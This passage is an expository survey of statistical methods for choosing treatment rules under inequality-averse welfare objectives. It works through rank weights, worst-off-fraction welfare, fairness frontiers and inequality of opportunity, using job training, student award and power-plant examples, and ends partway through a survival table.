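The estimates so far ignore the cost of training. A utilitarian can subtract the average cost per person without knowing who pays it. With rank weights, whether training is worthwhile can depend on who pays. Suppose the third person earns 30 and training costs 0.7 for each member of the pair. The weighted total without training is 110. With training it is 109.4 if the pair pay for themselves, 110.8 if all three split the cost equally and 113.6 if the third person pays it all. The agency should train the pair only in the second and third cases.

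Kitagawa and Tetenov derive general formulas for the first two arrangements but do not apply them to the trial. When everybody pays an equal share, representative income falls by that amount, because the rank weights average to one. Given the table of results, offering training to everybody therefore beats offering it to nobody as long as the charge per person is below $1,176 for the average, $654 for the standard Gini and $225 for k = 6. A flat charge takes as much from the poorest as from the richest, so as the charge rises, the planner who cares most about the poorest is the first to reject the programme.

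Training would cost about $1,600 per offer, based on GAO's figure of $2,400 per participant and two thirds of people taking up the offer. The net cost would be lower because many people in the control group also received training, which someone had to pay for. But a planner at k = 6 who charged all participants equally would need a net cost below $225 for training to be worthwhile, and would do much better to charge taxpayers outside the programme.

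### Dividing the average by the spread

A planner can also include the spread of outcomes in the objective. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) covers objectives that depend on both each person's outcome and a summary of the outcome distribution, such as its mean or median. Examples include the average of the poorer half divided by the overall average, and the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median. The application uses data on 11,008 people from the JTPA trial and maximises average earnings divided by the standard deviation of earnings.

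The permitted rules offer training to anyone whose earlier earnings fall below a cutoff, which can vary with education but cannot rise as education increases. Because the boundary can bend anywhere, this class has infinite VC dimension, and Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee does not apply. The method therefore uses a series of simpler classes, each allowing the boundary to bend at more points than the last. It learns a rule in each class from four fifths of the data, scores the rule on the remaining fifth and repeats this five times. A small penalty discourages very flexible classes. The theorem guarantees that the resulting rule's average regret is close to that of the best compromise between flexibility and sampling error, even though nobody knows that compromise in advance.

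In the JTPA data, the method chose the simplest of the five classes. Compared with a rule that maximises average earnings, the new rule lowers the average from $16,202 to $16,133, or 0.42%, and the standard deviation from $16,764 to $16,617, or 0.88%. These figures come from the full sample, which includes the data that produced the rule.

A more serious problem is that the objective can reward levelling down. With incomes of 4, 16 and 64, the average divided by the standard deviation is 1.08. If the richest person loses 14 and nobody else gains, the ratio rises to 1.20, while standard Gini welfare falls from 14.7 to 13.1. Halving everybody's income leaves the ratio unchanged. An agency that wants to help low earners without counting other people's losses as a benefit should use rank weights or a concave function instead.

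## The same job training data: maximising the average of the poorest fraction

A planner who wants to help low earners can also leave everyone else out of the objective. Fan and colleagues look for the training rule that gives the poorest fraction α of applicants the highest average earnings. They use the same 9,223 people from the JTPA trial as Kitagawa and Tetenov, and base their rules on the same two characteristics, education and earlier earnings. Their objective is the worst-off-fraction welfare defined earlier, which equals the plain average when α = 1 and approaches maximin as α nears 0. Financial risk managers use the same formula for losses and call it expected shortfall.

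This objective gives everyone in the poorest fraction α a weight of 1/α and everyone else a weight of zero. At α = 0.25 the lowest-ranked person has a weight of 4, compared with 2 under the standard Gini and 5 at k = 6. The weight stays at 4 up to the 25th percentile and then drops to zero, whereas at k = 6 it has fallen to 1.6 by the 25th percentile.

Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee requires a finite weight on the lowest rank. Worst-off-fraction welfare meets this requirement for any fixed α above 0, but pure maximin does not, because it puts all the weight on a single rank. Fan and colleagues place worst-off-fraction welfare outside the equality-minded class because a transfer between two people in the poorest fraction does not raise it. The guarantee still applies, because the proof's only other requirement is that weights never rise with rank, which is true of the weights here.

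Who is in the poorest fraction depends on the allocation. Suppose the grant in the first example would raise A's income from 4 to 12. A is the poorest of the three without the grant, but B, with 9, is the poorest once A has it. Similarly, training can lift some applicants out of the bottom quarter, which moves others into it, and time spent in training can lower a trainee's rank. The planner therefore cannot pick out the poorest quarter first and then design a rule for them.

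### A cutoff that turns the tail into an average

The way round this is to choose a cutoff η (eta) together with the rule. The average of the poorest fraction equals

W = max over η of { η + (1/α) · E[ min(Y(π) − η, 0) ] }.

The term min(Y − η, 0) is a person's shortfall below the cutoff η, written as a negative number, and it is 0 for anyone above the cutoff. Raising η by one dollar raises the first term by one dollar. It also adds a dollar to the shortfall of everyone below the cutoff, which lowers the second term by the share of people below the cutoff divided by α. Raising η therefore increases the formula's value until a fraction α of people are below it. At that point the second term equals the average of the poorest fraction minus η, so adding η gives that average.

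The table applies the formula to the three applicants with α = 2/3, which makes the objective the mean of the poorest two.

| Cutoff η | Nobody gets the grant | A gets it | B gets it | C gets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 6.5 | 7 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 80 | −1.5 | −1 | 2 | 3.5 |

The highest figure in each column is the true mean of the poorest two under that choice. The highest figure in the whole table is 10, so the grant goes to B. A planner who fixed the cutoff in advance could choose wrongly. With a cutoff of 9, the grant would go to A. With a cutoff of 80, which is above everyone's income, every gain would count in full and C would get the grant, as under a plain sum.

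For a fixed cutoff η, the objective is the average of a concave function that rises linearly up to η and is flat above it. The planner can then score each kind of person separately, which rank weights do not allow. If neither the form of the rule nor the number of places is limited, the best rule treats people when treatment would reduce their expected shortfall below η. The planner repeats this for many cutoffs and keeps the rule and cutoff that together give the highest value.

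### The doubly robust score

The reweighting used so far ignores everyone whose treatment differed from what the rule prescribes. Fan and colleagues use these people too, with the help of predictions. Write Zᵢ for person i's actual shortfall, mᵢ for the shortfall that a model predicts if the person gets what the rule prescribes, and pᵢ for the chance that the trial gave them that treatment. Let Mᵢ be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Each person's score is

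gᵢ = η + (1/α) · [ mᵢ + Mᵢ · (Zᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ ],

and the estimated welfare of a rule and a cutoff is the average score.

Suppose the rule would train someone whose true shortfall when trained is −600, and the model wrongly predicts −800. The trial trained two thirds of people. If it trained this person, the bracket is −800 + 200/(2/3) = −500. If it did not, the bracket is −800. Weighted by their chances, these two values average −600, which is the true shortfall even though the prediction was wrong. The score is also right on average if the predictions are correct and the chances of being trained are wrong, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust.

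In a trial, the chances of treatment are known and reweighting alone is right on average, so the predictions mainly reduce noise. In observational data, the planner has to estimate both the chances of treatment and the outcomes. The resulting bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two moderately accurate models can still give regret that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

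As in the Kenyan study, Fan and colleagues predict each person's shortfall with random forests fitted on other parts of the sample, a technique called cross-fitting. The objective jumps as people cross a rule's boundary, so the search for the best rule uses simulated annealing. This trial-and-error method accepts fewer and fewer changes that worsen the result as it runs, and it finds approximately the best rule.

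### What each rule does to the other objectives

The table gives estimated average earnings over 30 months, in dollars. The learned rules all divide applicants with a straight line.

| Rule | Poorest 25% | Poorest 30% | Poorest 50% | Poorest 80% | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer to nobody | 377 | 696 | 2,981 | 8,672 | 15,241 |
| Offer to everybody | 451 | 839 | 3,419 | 9,522 | 16,520 |
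| Best for the poorest 25% | 531 | 899 | 3,331 | 9,146 | 15,773 |
| Best for the poorest 30% | 525 | 918 | 3,485 | 9,451 | 16,093 |
| Best for the poorest 80% | 467 | 862 | 3,493 | 9,662 | 16,404 |
| Best for the average | 453 | 843 | 3,460 | 9,609 | 16,673 |

The rule that maximises the average of the poorest 25% offers training to 35% of applicants. The share rises to 51% when the rule uses the poorest 30%, and to 87% when it uses the poorest 80%. As with the rank weights, the number of training places is unlimited.

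The rule that maximises average earnings leaves the poorest quarter 14.6% worse off than the rule aimed at them, which lowers average earnings by only 5.4%. Fan and colleagues conclude that policymakers who want more equality should target a small fraction, such as the poorest 25% or 30%.

Per 100 applicants, moving from the average rule to the rule for the poorest quarter adds $78 for each of the poorest 25, or $1,950, and lowers total earnings by $90,000. The other 75 positions in the earnings distribution therefore lose about $1,230 each, or $47 for every dollar the poorest quarter gains. A planner who valued earnings logarithmically would be close to indifferent between the two rules, because the better-off three quarters earn about 45 times as much as the poorest quarter. This check is rough because it applies the logarithm to group averages rather than to individual earnings.

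The rule for the poorest 30% looks like a better trade-off. It gives the poorest quarter only $6 less than the rule for the poorest quarter does, and average earnings are $320 higher. An agency could also directly limit better-off applicants' losses. Fan and colleagues suggest, as future work, maximising the average of the poorest fraction provided that no rank ends up with less than it would have without the programme.

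### How little data the tail contains

The $78 gain may not be real. The estimate of $531 has a standard error of $47, or 9%, compared with 1.4% for the $16,673 estimate of the average. Fan and colleagues also compute a wider 95% interval that stays valid when several rules tie for best, and for the poorest quarter it runs from $146 to $915.

A second problem is that the rule with the highest estimated welfare has usually benefited from chance. To measure this, Fan and colleagues trained a neural network on the trial and used it to generate a million artificial applicants with earnings both with and without training, so the true welfare of every rule was known. They then drew samples and applied their method. For the poorest quarter, the estimated welfare of the chosen rule exceeded the true welfare of the best rule by an average of $82 in samples of 5,000 and $44 in samples of 10,000. The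 poorest quarter of the artificial applicants earn about twice as much as the poorest quarter of the real ones, so these figures do not apply exactly to the trial. But even the smaller figure, from samples about the size of the trial, is more than half the gain in question.

The problem is worse for smaller fractions. The smallest that Fan and colleagues use is α = 0.25. At α = 0.05, about 460 of the 9,223 people would determine the objective. For a rule that offers training to everybody, only about 310 of those 460 would actually have been offered it, and the rest would enter the objective only through predictions.

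Fan and colleagues prove a limit on regret that grows in proportion to 1/α. Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.05 multiplies the limit by five, and offsetting that would take 25 times as many participants, or about 230,000. Unlike the limit for Gini welfare, this one has explicit constants. A rough calculation with the trial's figures puts it above $200,000, while the objective itself is only about $531. The limit therefore guarantees nothing about these particular rules, but it does indicate how the difficulty grows as α falls.

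### Why a sample cannot reveal the worst case

At the maximin limit, more data do not help. Suppose that nobody would earn less than $1,000 without training, and that training raises almost everyone's earnings but leaves one person in 100,000 with nothing. A maximin planner who knew this would train nobody. But a trial with 6,150 trained people would have a 94% chance of including no such case, and its data would then look just like data from a population that training never harms, where the planner should train everybody. A larger trial would include cases this rare but could miss rarer ones. No method can therefore guarantee a small regret for every population that might have produced the sample.

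The average of a poorest fraction does not have this problem, because rare cases have limited weight. In the JTPA data, leaving one person in 100,000 with nothing would lower the average of the poorest quarter by at most about 11 cents.

Learning a maximin rule requires an extra assumption, for instance that every possible outcome has a known minimum probability. The alternative is to apply maximin to the averages of a few large groups, which a sample can estimate. Even with perfect data, maximin may rank all rules for offering job training equally. If some people of every kind would earn nothing with or without an offer, the lowest income is zero under every rule.

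### Worst-off people and worst possible worlds

"Maximin" can refer to the worst-off person or to the worst state of the world. Zambrano's framework separates the two by giving each policy a distribution of incomes in every possible state. Suppose there are two equally likely states. Rule P gives two people incomes of 4 and 40 in both states, while rule Q gives them 15 each in one state and 5 each in the other. A utilitarian who prepares for the worst state chooses P, because its average income is always 22 and Q's could be 5. A planner who averages the poorest person's income over the states chooses Q, by 10 to 4. Both could say they were using maximin. Kitagawa and Tetenov use both kinds of idea, with an objective that gives weight to the worst-off people and a guarantee that covers the worst possible population.

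Worst-off-fraction welfare belongs to both families. Fan and colleagues show that it equals the lowest average a rule could produce in any population where no outcome is more than 1/α times as common as in the trial. Suppose an agency takes a rule to a new county and fears that bad outcomes could be up to four times as common there. In the worst such county, everybody resembles the poorest quarter of the trial, so the county's average is that quarter's average. A utilitarian who guards against this worst case therefore chooses the same rule as a planner who cares only about the poorest quarter.

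This gives utilitarians a reason to use the rule, but it does not give anyone a moral reason to favour the poor. If the agency learned that the new county was exactly like the trial population, the cautious utilitarian would go back to α = 1, while the planner who favours the poor on moral grounds would stay at 0.25. The utilitarian would choose α based on how far populations differ, and the other planner would choose it based on how many people should have priority.

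The set of populations is also a rather odd description of uncertainty. It includes counties where people with the same records as the trial's participants all happen to be the unlucky ones, and the worst county can differ from rule to rule. It leaves out any county where some people earn less than anyone in the trial did. An agency that mainly expects more applicants without a diploma would do better to reweight the trial by education.

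### Maximising a percentile

An older approach is to maximise one percentile of the outcome distribution. *Successive classification learning for estimating quantile optimal treatment regimes* (2025) follows Wang and colleagues (2018) in defining the best rule as the one that gives the highest outcome at a chosen percentile, such as the 10th. *Interactive Q-learning for Probabilities and Quantiles* (2014) had already developed such rules for patients who receive two treatments in sequence. It did so because rules with the best average can also spread outcomes more widely, at the expense of the patients who do worst.

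Fan and colleagues simulate a case like this. For someone in the middle of the group that the average-maximising rule treats, treatment raises the expected outcome from 20.3 to 21.8 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2.6, but lowers the 10th percentile from 19.0 to 18.5. Of the four objectives they compare, maximising the average produces the widest distribution of outcomes, followed by the standard Gini, the 10th percentile and the average of the poorest tenth. The narrower distributions contain fewer very good outcomes as well as fewer very bad ones.

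In a simulation with 100,000 patients, *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) finds that switching from the rule that maximises the average to the rule that maximises the 10th percentile raises that percentile from −0.327 to 0.126 but lowers the average.

A planner who maximises a percentile can count help for the poorest as a loss. Suppose nine people earn 10, one earns nothing, and the planner maximises the second-lowest income, which is 10. If one of the nine gives 5 to the person with nothing, the second-lowest income falls to 5. The mean of the poorest two stays at 5, and the lowest income, which a maximin planner maximises, rises from 0 to 5. Burgh and Melo exclude percentiles from their framework because of a closely related problem, that a percentile can fall when a planner replaces two policies with a blend of them.

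### When people choose for themselves

The JTPA estimates above measure the effect of offering training. The effect of taking part is harder to estimate, because people who enrol may differ from those who do not in unrecorded ways. Burgh and Melo's September 2026 paper extends objectives of this kind to such cases.

The method ranks people with the same characteristics by how willing they are to enrol. The marginal treatment effect is the average gain at each point in the ranking. Researchers can estimate gains at different points using something that changes enrolment without directly affecting outcomes, such as a random offer. *Welfare Analysis via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2020) shows that these gains, averaged over the whole ranking, are enough to find a rule's average welfare. Burgh and Melo replace average welfare with a family of objectives that includes the average of the poorest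 fraction.

Marginal treatment effects give average gains, not the full distribution of outcomes, so Burgh and Melo rank people by the average outcome for their characteristics. This makes their objective ex ante, while Fan and colleagues use an ex post one. If everyone has the same characteristics, and half end up at 4 and half at 64, the average of the poorest half is 4 by the ex post measure and 34 by the ex ante one. Burgh and Melo prove that the ex ante figure is never below the ex post one, but their general bound on how far it can be above is wider than the whole range of outcomes.

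Concern for the poorest quarter changed the rule much more in the college example than in the JTPA data. The college example uses 3,010 young American men and has places for half of them. The rule that maximises average log wages gives places to 83% of the Black men and 40% of the others, while the rule for the poorest quarter gives places to 99.9% and 35%. The objective does not include race, but Black men in the sample had lower predicted wages and larger estimated gains. Unlike Kitagawa and Tetenov's rules, the rule does use race as a characteristic.

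The estimated gains are hard to believe. They rely on comparing men by whether their county had a four-year college, which only weakly predicts whether a man finished a degree. The standard estimate from this comparison is that a degree adds 1.39 to log wages, roughly quadrupling wages.

Burgh and Melo also examine a planner who ignores self-selection. In the college data, this planner largely agrees with them about who would be badly off without a degree, but the two sets of estimated gains are almost uncorrelated (0.003), and the resulting rules differ for 26% of the men. In a simulation where treatment harms the most disadvantaged 9% of people, the correct rule for the poorest quarter starts treating people just above that group. The planner who ignores self-selection overestimates the gains and treats the harmed group as well. Welfare at the first percentile is 0.84 under this planner's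 rule, compared with 1.02 under either the correct rule or the rule that maximises the average.

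## Student awards: welfare inside groups and fairness between them

The objectives in the job training studies don't depend on which group a person belongs to. Some planners care how a rule affects women compared with men, or poor areas compared with rich ones. In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic show how to choose a rule for two groups without deciding in advance how much weight each group gets. Their example is a programme for student entrepreneurs in which 26.6% of the applicants were women.

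Write W₁ for the average gain that a rule brings the women, W₀ for the average gain it brings the men and p for the women's share of applicants. A utilitarian planner maximises

p · W₁ + (1 − p) · W₀.

Women are a share p = 0.266 of applicants, so a rule that raises their average gain by 0.10 and lowers the men's by 0.04 reduces the weighted sum, because 0.266 × 0.10 is less than 0.734 × 0.04. Viviano and Bradic object that this sum disproportionately favours the majority. A utilitarian would reply that one woman's gain counts as much as one man's, and that women have less total weight only because fewer of them applied.

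The weights matter only when the groups' interests conflict. If there are enough awards for everyone who would benefit, and the rule can take gender into account, the planner can give each group its own best rule whatever the weights are. Conflict arises when awards are scarce or when the law forbids using gender. Suppose an award helps men who study engineering and harms women who do. A gender-blind rule has to treat all engineering students alike, and maximizing an unweighted sum of welfare will usually favor the men because there are more of them.

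### Efficiency first, then fairness

A rule is Pareto optimal if no other permitted rule makes one group better off without making the other worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such rules. Viviano and Bradic's planner picks the least unfair rule on the frontier. The planner also decides how to measure unfairness, for example by the difference between the groups' selection rates or between their average gains.

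The fairest rule may help nobody if the choice isn't limited to rules on the frontier. Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply, and there are enough awards for half of the applicants. An award raises a woman's chance of working in a start-up by 0.4 and a man's by 0.1. If unfairness is the gap between the two groups' average gains, giving no awards is perfectly fair, because both gains are zero. That rule is not on the frontier, because it leaves awards unused. Among the rules that use every award, the gap is zero when 20% of women and 80% of men get one, and each group gains 0.08 on average.

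This allocation is better than making no awards, but it gives up a substantial amount of welfare. If all the awards went to women, the average gain across all applicants would be 0.20. A planner who stays on the frontier wastes no awards but can still give most of them to the people who gain least.

The two steps also do not combine into a single ranking of all rules. Suppose rule P gives the two groups average gains of 8 and 4, rule Q gives them 3 and 3, and rule R gives them 2 and 5. P beats Q because it is better for both groups. In the other two pairs, neither rule is better for both groups, so the one with the smaller gap between groups wins. Q therefore beats R and R beats P, which makes the preferences circular. The procedure still selects a rule, because it drops Q first and then chooses R over P, but R has a much lower total than P.

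### Estimating the frontier

Viviano and Bradic find the frontier with a result that goes back to the economist Takashi Negishi in 1960. They describe it as the set of rules that maximise

α · W₁ + (1 − α) · W₀

for some weight α between 0 and 1. The plain sum is the case α = p. The planner does not choose α, because the search for the least unfair rule settles it.

The estimate starts from doubly robust scores like those in Fan and colleagues' study. The planner takes about √n equally spaced values of α, or 18 for the 335 applicants here, and for each one calculates the highest weighted sum that any permitted rule can achieve. Many rules may tie for a maximum. Rather than list them, the planner uses an optimisation program to find the least unfair permitted rule that comes within a small margin of the maximum for at least one value of α.

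The theorems require a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With high probability, the rules within the margin then include the whole true frontier, and the chosen rule's unfairness exceeds the frontier's minimum by an amount that shrinks at the same rate. The student awards application uses a margin of about one millionth, far below 1/√335 ≈ 0.055, so these guarantees do not cover it.

### Who gets the awards

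The data come from a 2017 article by the economists Lyons and Zhang about a training and incubation programme for undergraduates in North America. Of the 335 finalists, 53% took part. The outcome is whether a finalist worked in a start-up after the programme ended. Participation was not random, so the estimates adjust for recorded characteristics, including a score for the applicant's quality. The permitted rules add up points for an applicant's characteristics and give an award to anyone above a cutoff, with at most 150 awards in total.

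Viviano and Bradic use three measures of unfairness. The first, "envy", measures whether members of one gender would do better with the other's characteristics and chances of an award. The signed selection gap is the men's selection rate minus the women's, and the absolute selection gap is the size of that difference. Viviano and Bradic compare the resulting rules with three that maximise the plain sum, two of which are not allowed to use gender.

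The table gives the results when the rules can use years to graduation, entrepreneurial experience, region, degree subject and school rank. The figures for women and men are each group's average gain plus a baseline, and the figure for all applicants is the average of the two, weighted by group size.

| Rule | Women | Men | All applicants | Weight α on women's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
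| Plain sum | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| Plain sum, gender-blind | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.266 |
| Plain sum, gender-blind, women must gain at least as much as men | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.283 | 0.266 |
| Least envy | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.300 | 0.384 |
| Smallest signed selection gap | 0.432 | 0.224 | 0.279 | 0.847 |
| Smallest absolute selection gap | 0.433 | 0.208 | 0.268 | 0.924 |

Requiring women to gain at least as much as men leaves both groups worse off than the unrestricted plain sum does. This result is Viviano and Bradic's main argument against fairness constraints, since imposing one can harm everyone, including the group it was meant to protect.

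Their method also has a drawback. Compared with the plain sum, the rule with the smallest absolute selection gap raises the women's figure by 0.057 and lowers the men's by 0.064. Among the 335 finalists, that means about 5 more women and 16 fewer men working in start-ups. Compared with the rule that has the smallest signed gap, it raises the women's figure by 0.001 and lowers the men's by 0.016. Both rules count as efficient because the frontier includes any rule that is even slightly better for one group.

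Viviano and Bradic see it as an advantage that the planner does not have to justify a particular weight for each group to the public, which would be hard. But choosing an unfairness measure still implies a weight. At α = 0.924, one woman's gain counts about 34 times as much as one man's, after adjusting for group size. A ratio of about 3 would be enough to prefer this rule to the plain sum. An agency that had to announce either number might think harder about whether it wanted equal selection rates.

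A planner who applied maximin to the two groups would instead choose the gender-blind plain sum. Men have the lower figure under all six rules, and their figure is highest under this one, at 0.285. The rule with the smallest absolute selection gap has the lowest figure for men and the widest gap between the groups' outcomes, so equalizing selection rates here conflicts with giving priority to the worse-off group.

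None of these differences is well established. There are only about 89 women in the data. If half of them took part, the standard error of a simple comparison between participants and non-participants would be about 0.10, nearly twice the women's gain from the fairer rule.

The signed gap has a further problem, because it keeps falling as a rule favours women beyond parity. Viviano and Bradic ran simulations with 600 applicants modelled on the same data. Among linear cutoff rules, the one that was least unfair under their method selected women at a rate 62 percentage points higher than it selected men. Under that rule, women's welfare was 9.4 on their scale and men's was 12.0. A competing rule that maximised total welfare under a tight limit on the gap in gains gave women 9.3 and men 14.6.

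### A group average can hide the worst-off person

All of these comparisons use averages within each group. Suppose group A has two members, who get 2 and 18 under policy 1 and 8 and 10 under policy 2. Group B's two members get 12 each under both policies. The table summarises group A's outcomes in four ways, and group B's figure is always 12.

| Measure inside the group | Group A, policy 1 | Group A, policy 2 | Gap to group B, policy 1 | Gap to group B, policy 2 |
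| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 10 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Representative income, square roots | 8.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard Gini welfare | 6 | 8.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Minimum | 2 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

Measured by averages, policy 1 looks better for group A and fairer between the groups, but it leaves somebody at 2. Under the other three measures, policy 2 looks better on both counts.

The frontier makes this worse because it can exclude a policy before the planner considers fairness. Group B is indifferent between the two policies, so when the planner uses averages, policy 1 is Pareto superior and the frontier excludes policy 2. No weight on group A or measure of unfairness can then make the planner choose policy 2. When the planner uses square roots instead, the frontier excludes policy 1. Applying maximin between the groups does not help, because maximin over group averages also chooses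 policy 1.

The student awards cannot show this difference because the outcome is either yes or no. Applying a concave function to it only changes its scale, and rank-weighted welfare rises whenever the share of people in start-ups rises. Both measures therefore rank the rules within each group as the average does, so the frontier stays the same. The choice of measure would matter if the outcome were income.

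### What survives a different measure

Viviano and Bradic list non-utilitarian welfare inside groups as a direction for future work in their conclusion. The supplement to the 2021 version of *Fair Policy Targeting* covers further notions of unfairness but has no section on other welfare measures. The rest of this discussion is therefore derived from their definitions and is not a published result.

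The method still works with a concave transformation f, because the planner can treat f(Y) as the outcome, as in a single population. The weighted sums, doubly robust scores and 1/√n rate all carry over. But the theorems assume bounded outcomes, so the planner cannot use logarithms if anyone might earn nothing. A planner who wants to measure the gap between groups in dollars has to convert each group's welfare into representative income. This conversion makes unfairness harder to minimise but does not change the frontier, because representative income rises whenever the average of f(Y) does.

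Rank weights are different. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, everybody has 4 without treatment and 16 with it, and there are places for half of all the people. If a share q of group A gets a place, a share 1 − q of group B does. Everyone within a group has the same record, so the planner has to draw lots. Calculated as before from the poorer member of each random pair, the standard Gini welfare of the two groups is

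W_A = 4 + 12q² and W_B = 4 + 12(1 − q)².

Raising q always helps group A and hurts group B, so every value of q is on the frontier. But a weighted sum of the two squares is highest at one end of the range of q, whatever the weights. A search that uses weighted sums therefore finds only the rules that give every place to one group, where the groups have welfare of 16 and 4. It misses the equal split, the fairest rule on the frontier, where both groups have welfare of 7 and the gap is zero.

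The reason is that the 2021 supplement's proof requires the possible pairs of group welfare levels to form a convex set. If one rule gives the groups welfare of 16 and 4 and another gives 4 and 16, a coin toss between them gives each group an average of 10 when welfare is linear in the policy. Under Gini welfare, which penalises lotteries, the coin toss gives each group only 7. Measuring welfare by the average of a group's poorest fraction has the same problem.

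Without lotteries, weighted sums can miss Pareto optimal rules even when the planner uses plain averages. Suppose there are only three rules, which give the two groups (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third is Pareto optimal, but one of the other two always has a higher weighted sum. The student awards application mainly uses rules without lotteries. In the supplement, rules with lotteries do at least as well as those without, apart from small computing errors, as one would expect if the frontier without lotteries had inward dents that lotteries could fill.

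A simple repair is to maximise group A's welfare subject to a minimum for group B, then raise the minimum step by step. This traces the frontier for any measure the planner can compute. The computation is harder, because Gini welfare depends on pairs of people, and the estimates are noisier, because each group's distribution comes only from its own members.

### Regret, parity and desert

A planner can compare groups by how far each falls short of what it could have had, rather than by how well off each is. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, defines a group's regret as the difference between its average gain under the rule and its average gain if the rule treated exactly those members who benefit. The planner then minimises the largest regret. This does not give priority to the poor, because a prosperous group with a lot to gain can have the largest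 regret, while a destitute group that the treatment cannot help has none.

Bong uses the measure to study applicants who can change their records without becoming better candidates, for example by joining a relative's credit card account to improve a credit history. In one illustration, members of one group can raise their apparent gain by up to 0.90, and members of the other by up to 0.35. A common cutoff of 0.90 excludes everybody the programme would harm, but it also excludes members of the second group whose true gains are below 0.55. Separate cutoffs of 0.90 and 0.35 would give both groups their ideal allocation, but the agency would have to hold them to different standards. When everybody can change their records equally easily, one cutoff serves total welfare, safety and fairness.

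Most fairness constraints in computer science concern decisions or errors, not welfare. Kuppler and colleagues find that the common ones have a narrow basis in theories of distributive justice. Metrics that implement equality of opportunity make sense when people should get a good because they deserve it, but fail when the aim is equality, priority to the worse-off, or ensuring everybody has enough. For instance, Policies 1 and 2 above could select the same number of people from each group, and a metric based on selection rates would not distinguish them.

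Kuppler and colleagues recommend separating the prediction from the decision. An employment office may predict which jobseekers will still be out of work in six months, but the prediction does not determine who should get a training place. A prioritarian would rank people by hardship, a sufficientarian would favor those below a threshold, and someone who believes in desert might reward past contributions. Checking whether predictions are equally accurate for men and women does not determine which of these principles the office should use.

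### Inequality that people cannot help

Some people accept inequality that results from effort but not inequality that results from family background. Terschuur builds this distinction into the welfare function. Inequality of opportunity is the part of inequality that circumstances outside a person's control, such as sex, race or parental income, can explain. Let γ(X) be the average outcome among people with circumstances X. The planner maximises

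W = E[Y] · (1 − G(γ(X))),

where G is the Gini coefficient of these averages. Everyone with the same circumstances counts as having the same outcome.

If membership of group A or B is the only circumstance, this objective gives 10.5 for policy 1 and 9.75 for policy 2, so it ranks policy 1 higher even though that policy leaves one person at 2. Standard Gini welfare across all four people gives 8.0 and 9.6, so it ranks policy 2 higher. A defender of Terschuur's objective would say that the difference between 2 and 18 is unrelated to group membership and may reflect choices, but it may also reflect luck or unrecorded circumstances. As the data include more circumstances, the objective moves closer to ordinary inequality aversion, so the moral judgement partly depends on which questions were in the survey.

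The Kenyan study put an average inside a concave function as an approximation. Here the objective itself is a concave function of an average, γ, but the planner has to estimate γ, and errors in the estimate carry over into estimated welfare. Terschuur's scores correct for this by adding the prediction error multiplied by the slope of the function. Suppose welfare is 2√γ, the model predicts 16 and the true average is 18. The uncorrected value is 8. The slope at 16 is 1/4, so the correction adds 2 × 1/4 on average and gives 8.5, close to the true value of 8.485.

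In the American preschool data, the rule that minimised inequality of opportunity while valuing average earnings was the same as the rule that maximised average earnings alone. Preschool helped children from poorer and less educated families more, so maximising the average already reduced inequality of opportunity a great deal. Terschuur stresses that this result is specific to these data.

Terschuur also considers a planner who cares only about mobility between generations. The planner measures mobility with Kendall's τ, which compares pairs of people to see whether the one with richer parents also earns more. It runs from −1 to 1, and the planner tries to bring it as close as possible to a target. Like the ordinary Gini rule, the mobility rule sent some children to preschool although attending would lower their earnings. The mobility objective does not include average earnings, so a planner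 could reach the target by holding back children from rich families. These results assume that the recorded family background accounts for who attended preschool. Terschuur also doubts whether allocating places by family background would be enforceable or ethical.

### When one decision affects both groups

An award goes to one student, but a cleaner power plant helps everybody downwind. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (Kim, Nethery and colleagues, 2026) adapts Viviano and Bradic's method to scrubbers, which remove at least 90% of a coal plant's sulphur dioxide. It combines data on 459 American plants with a model of how wind carries pollution and with 2005 death rates among 2.2 million people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The poorer group is the quarter of ZIP codes where the largest share of these people also qualify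 for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. The planner cannot treat only one group, but can shift the balance between them by choosing different plants.

Kim and colleagues estimate that 99% of scrubbers would reduce deaths, but that poorer ZIP codes would benefit less than others. Their method chooses the rule on the frontier that has the smallest gap in benefits and fits a budget. Scrubbers for all 459 plants would cost about $48.8 billion. Starting with no scrubbers, the method needs at least 12% of that sum to find a fair and efficient rule. Starting from the scrubbers that existed in 2005, it needs 30%.

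At a given budget, the fair rule narrows the gap but saves fewer lives than the rule that maximises total welfare, and the better-off ZIP codes lose benefits. Kim and colleagues conclude that reaching fairness means treating less. This should worry a prioritarian, because if nearly every scrubber saves lives in both groups, treating less to narrow the gap is levelling down, which the frontier was supposed to prevent. A maximin planner would ignore the gap and treat the plants where treatment most helps the poorer ZIP codes.

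They also tried guaranteeing the better-off ZIP codes the benefits those areas would get if the planner maximised total welfare with a budget of 20% of the full cost. A fair rule then needed a budget of at least 30%, an increase of about $4.9 billion, and the gap between the groups was wider than without the guarantee. Guaranteeing the benefits available with a 50% budget required at least 60%.

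## A Medicaid waiting list: when welfare depends on each person's gain

A planner can check a promise to a group, such as the better-off ZIP codes, by estimating the group's average gain from data. A promise that no individual will lose is harder to check because it depends on what each person would have had otherwise. Objectives such as rank weights avoid this problem because they depend only on how many people end up at each level, not on who moved up or down.

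### The same survival rates, with and without losers

Suppose a trial finds that 49% of patients survive with a drug and 21% without it, with the same rates for women and men. The table shows two populations that would produce these results. The example comes from Mueller and Pearl's *Personalized decision making* (2023).

| Type of patient | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survive only with the drug (saved) | 28% | 49% |
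| Survive only without the drug (harmed) | 0% | 21% |
| Survive either way | 21% | 0% |
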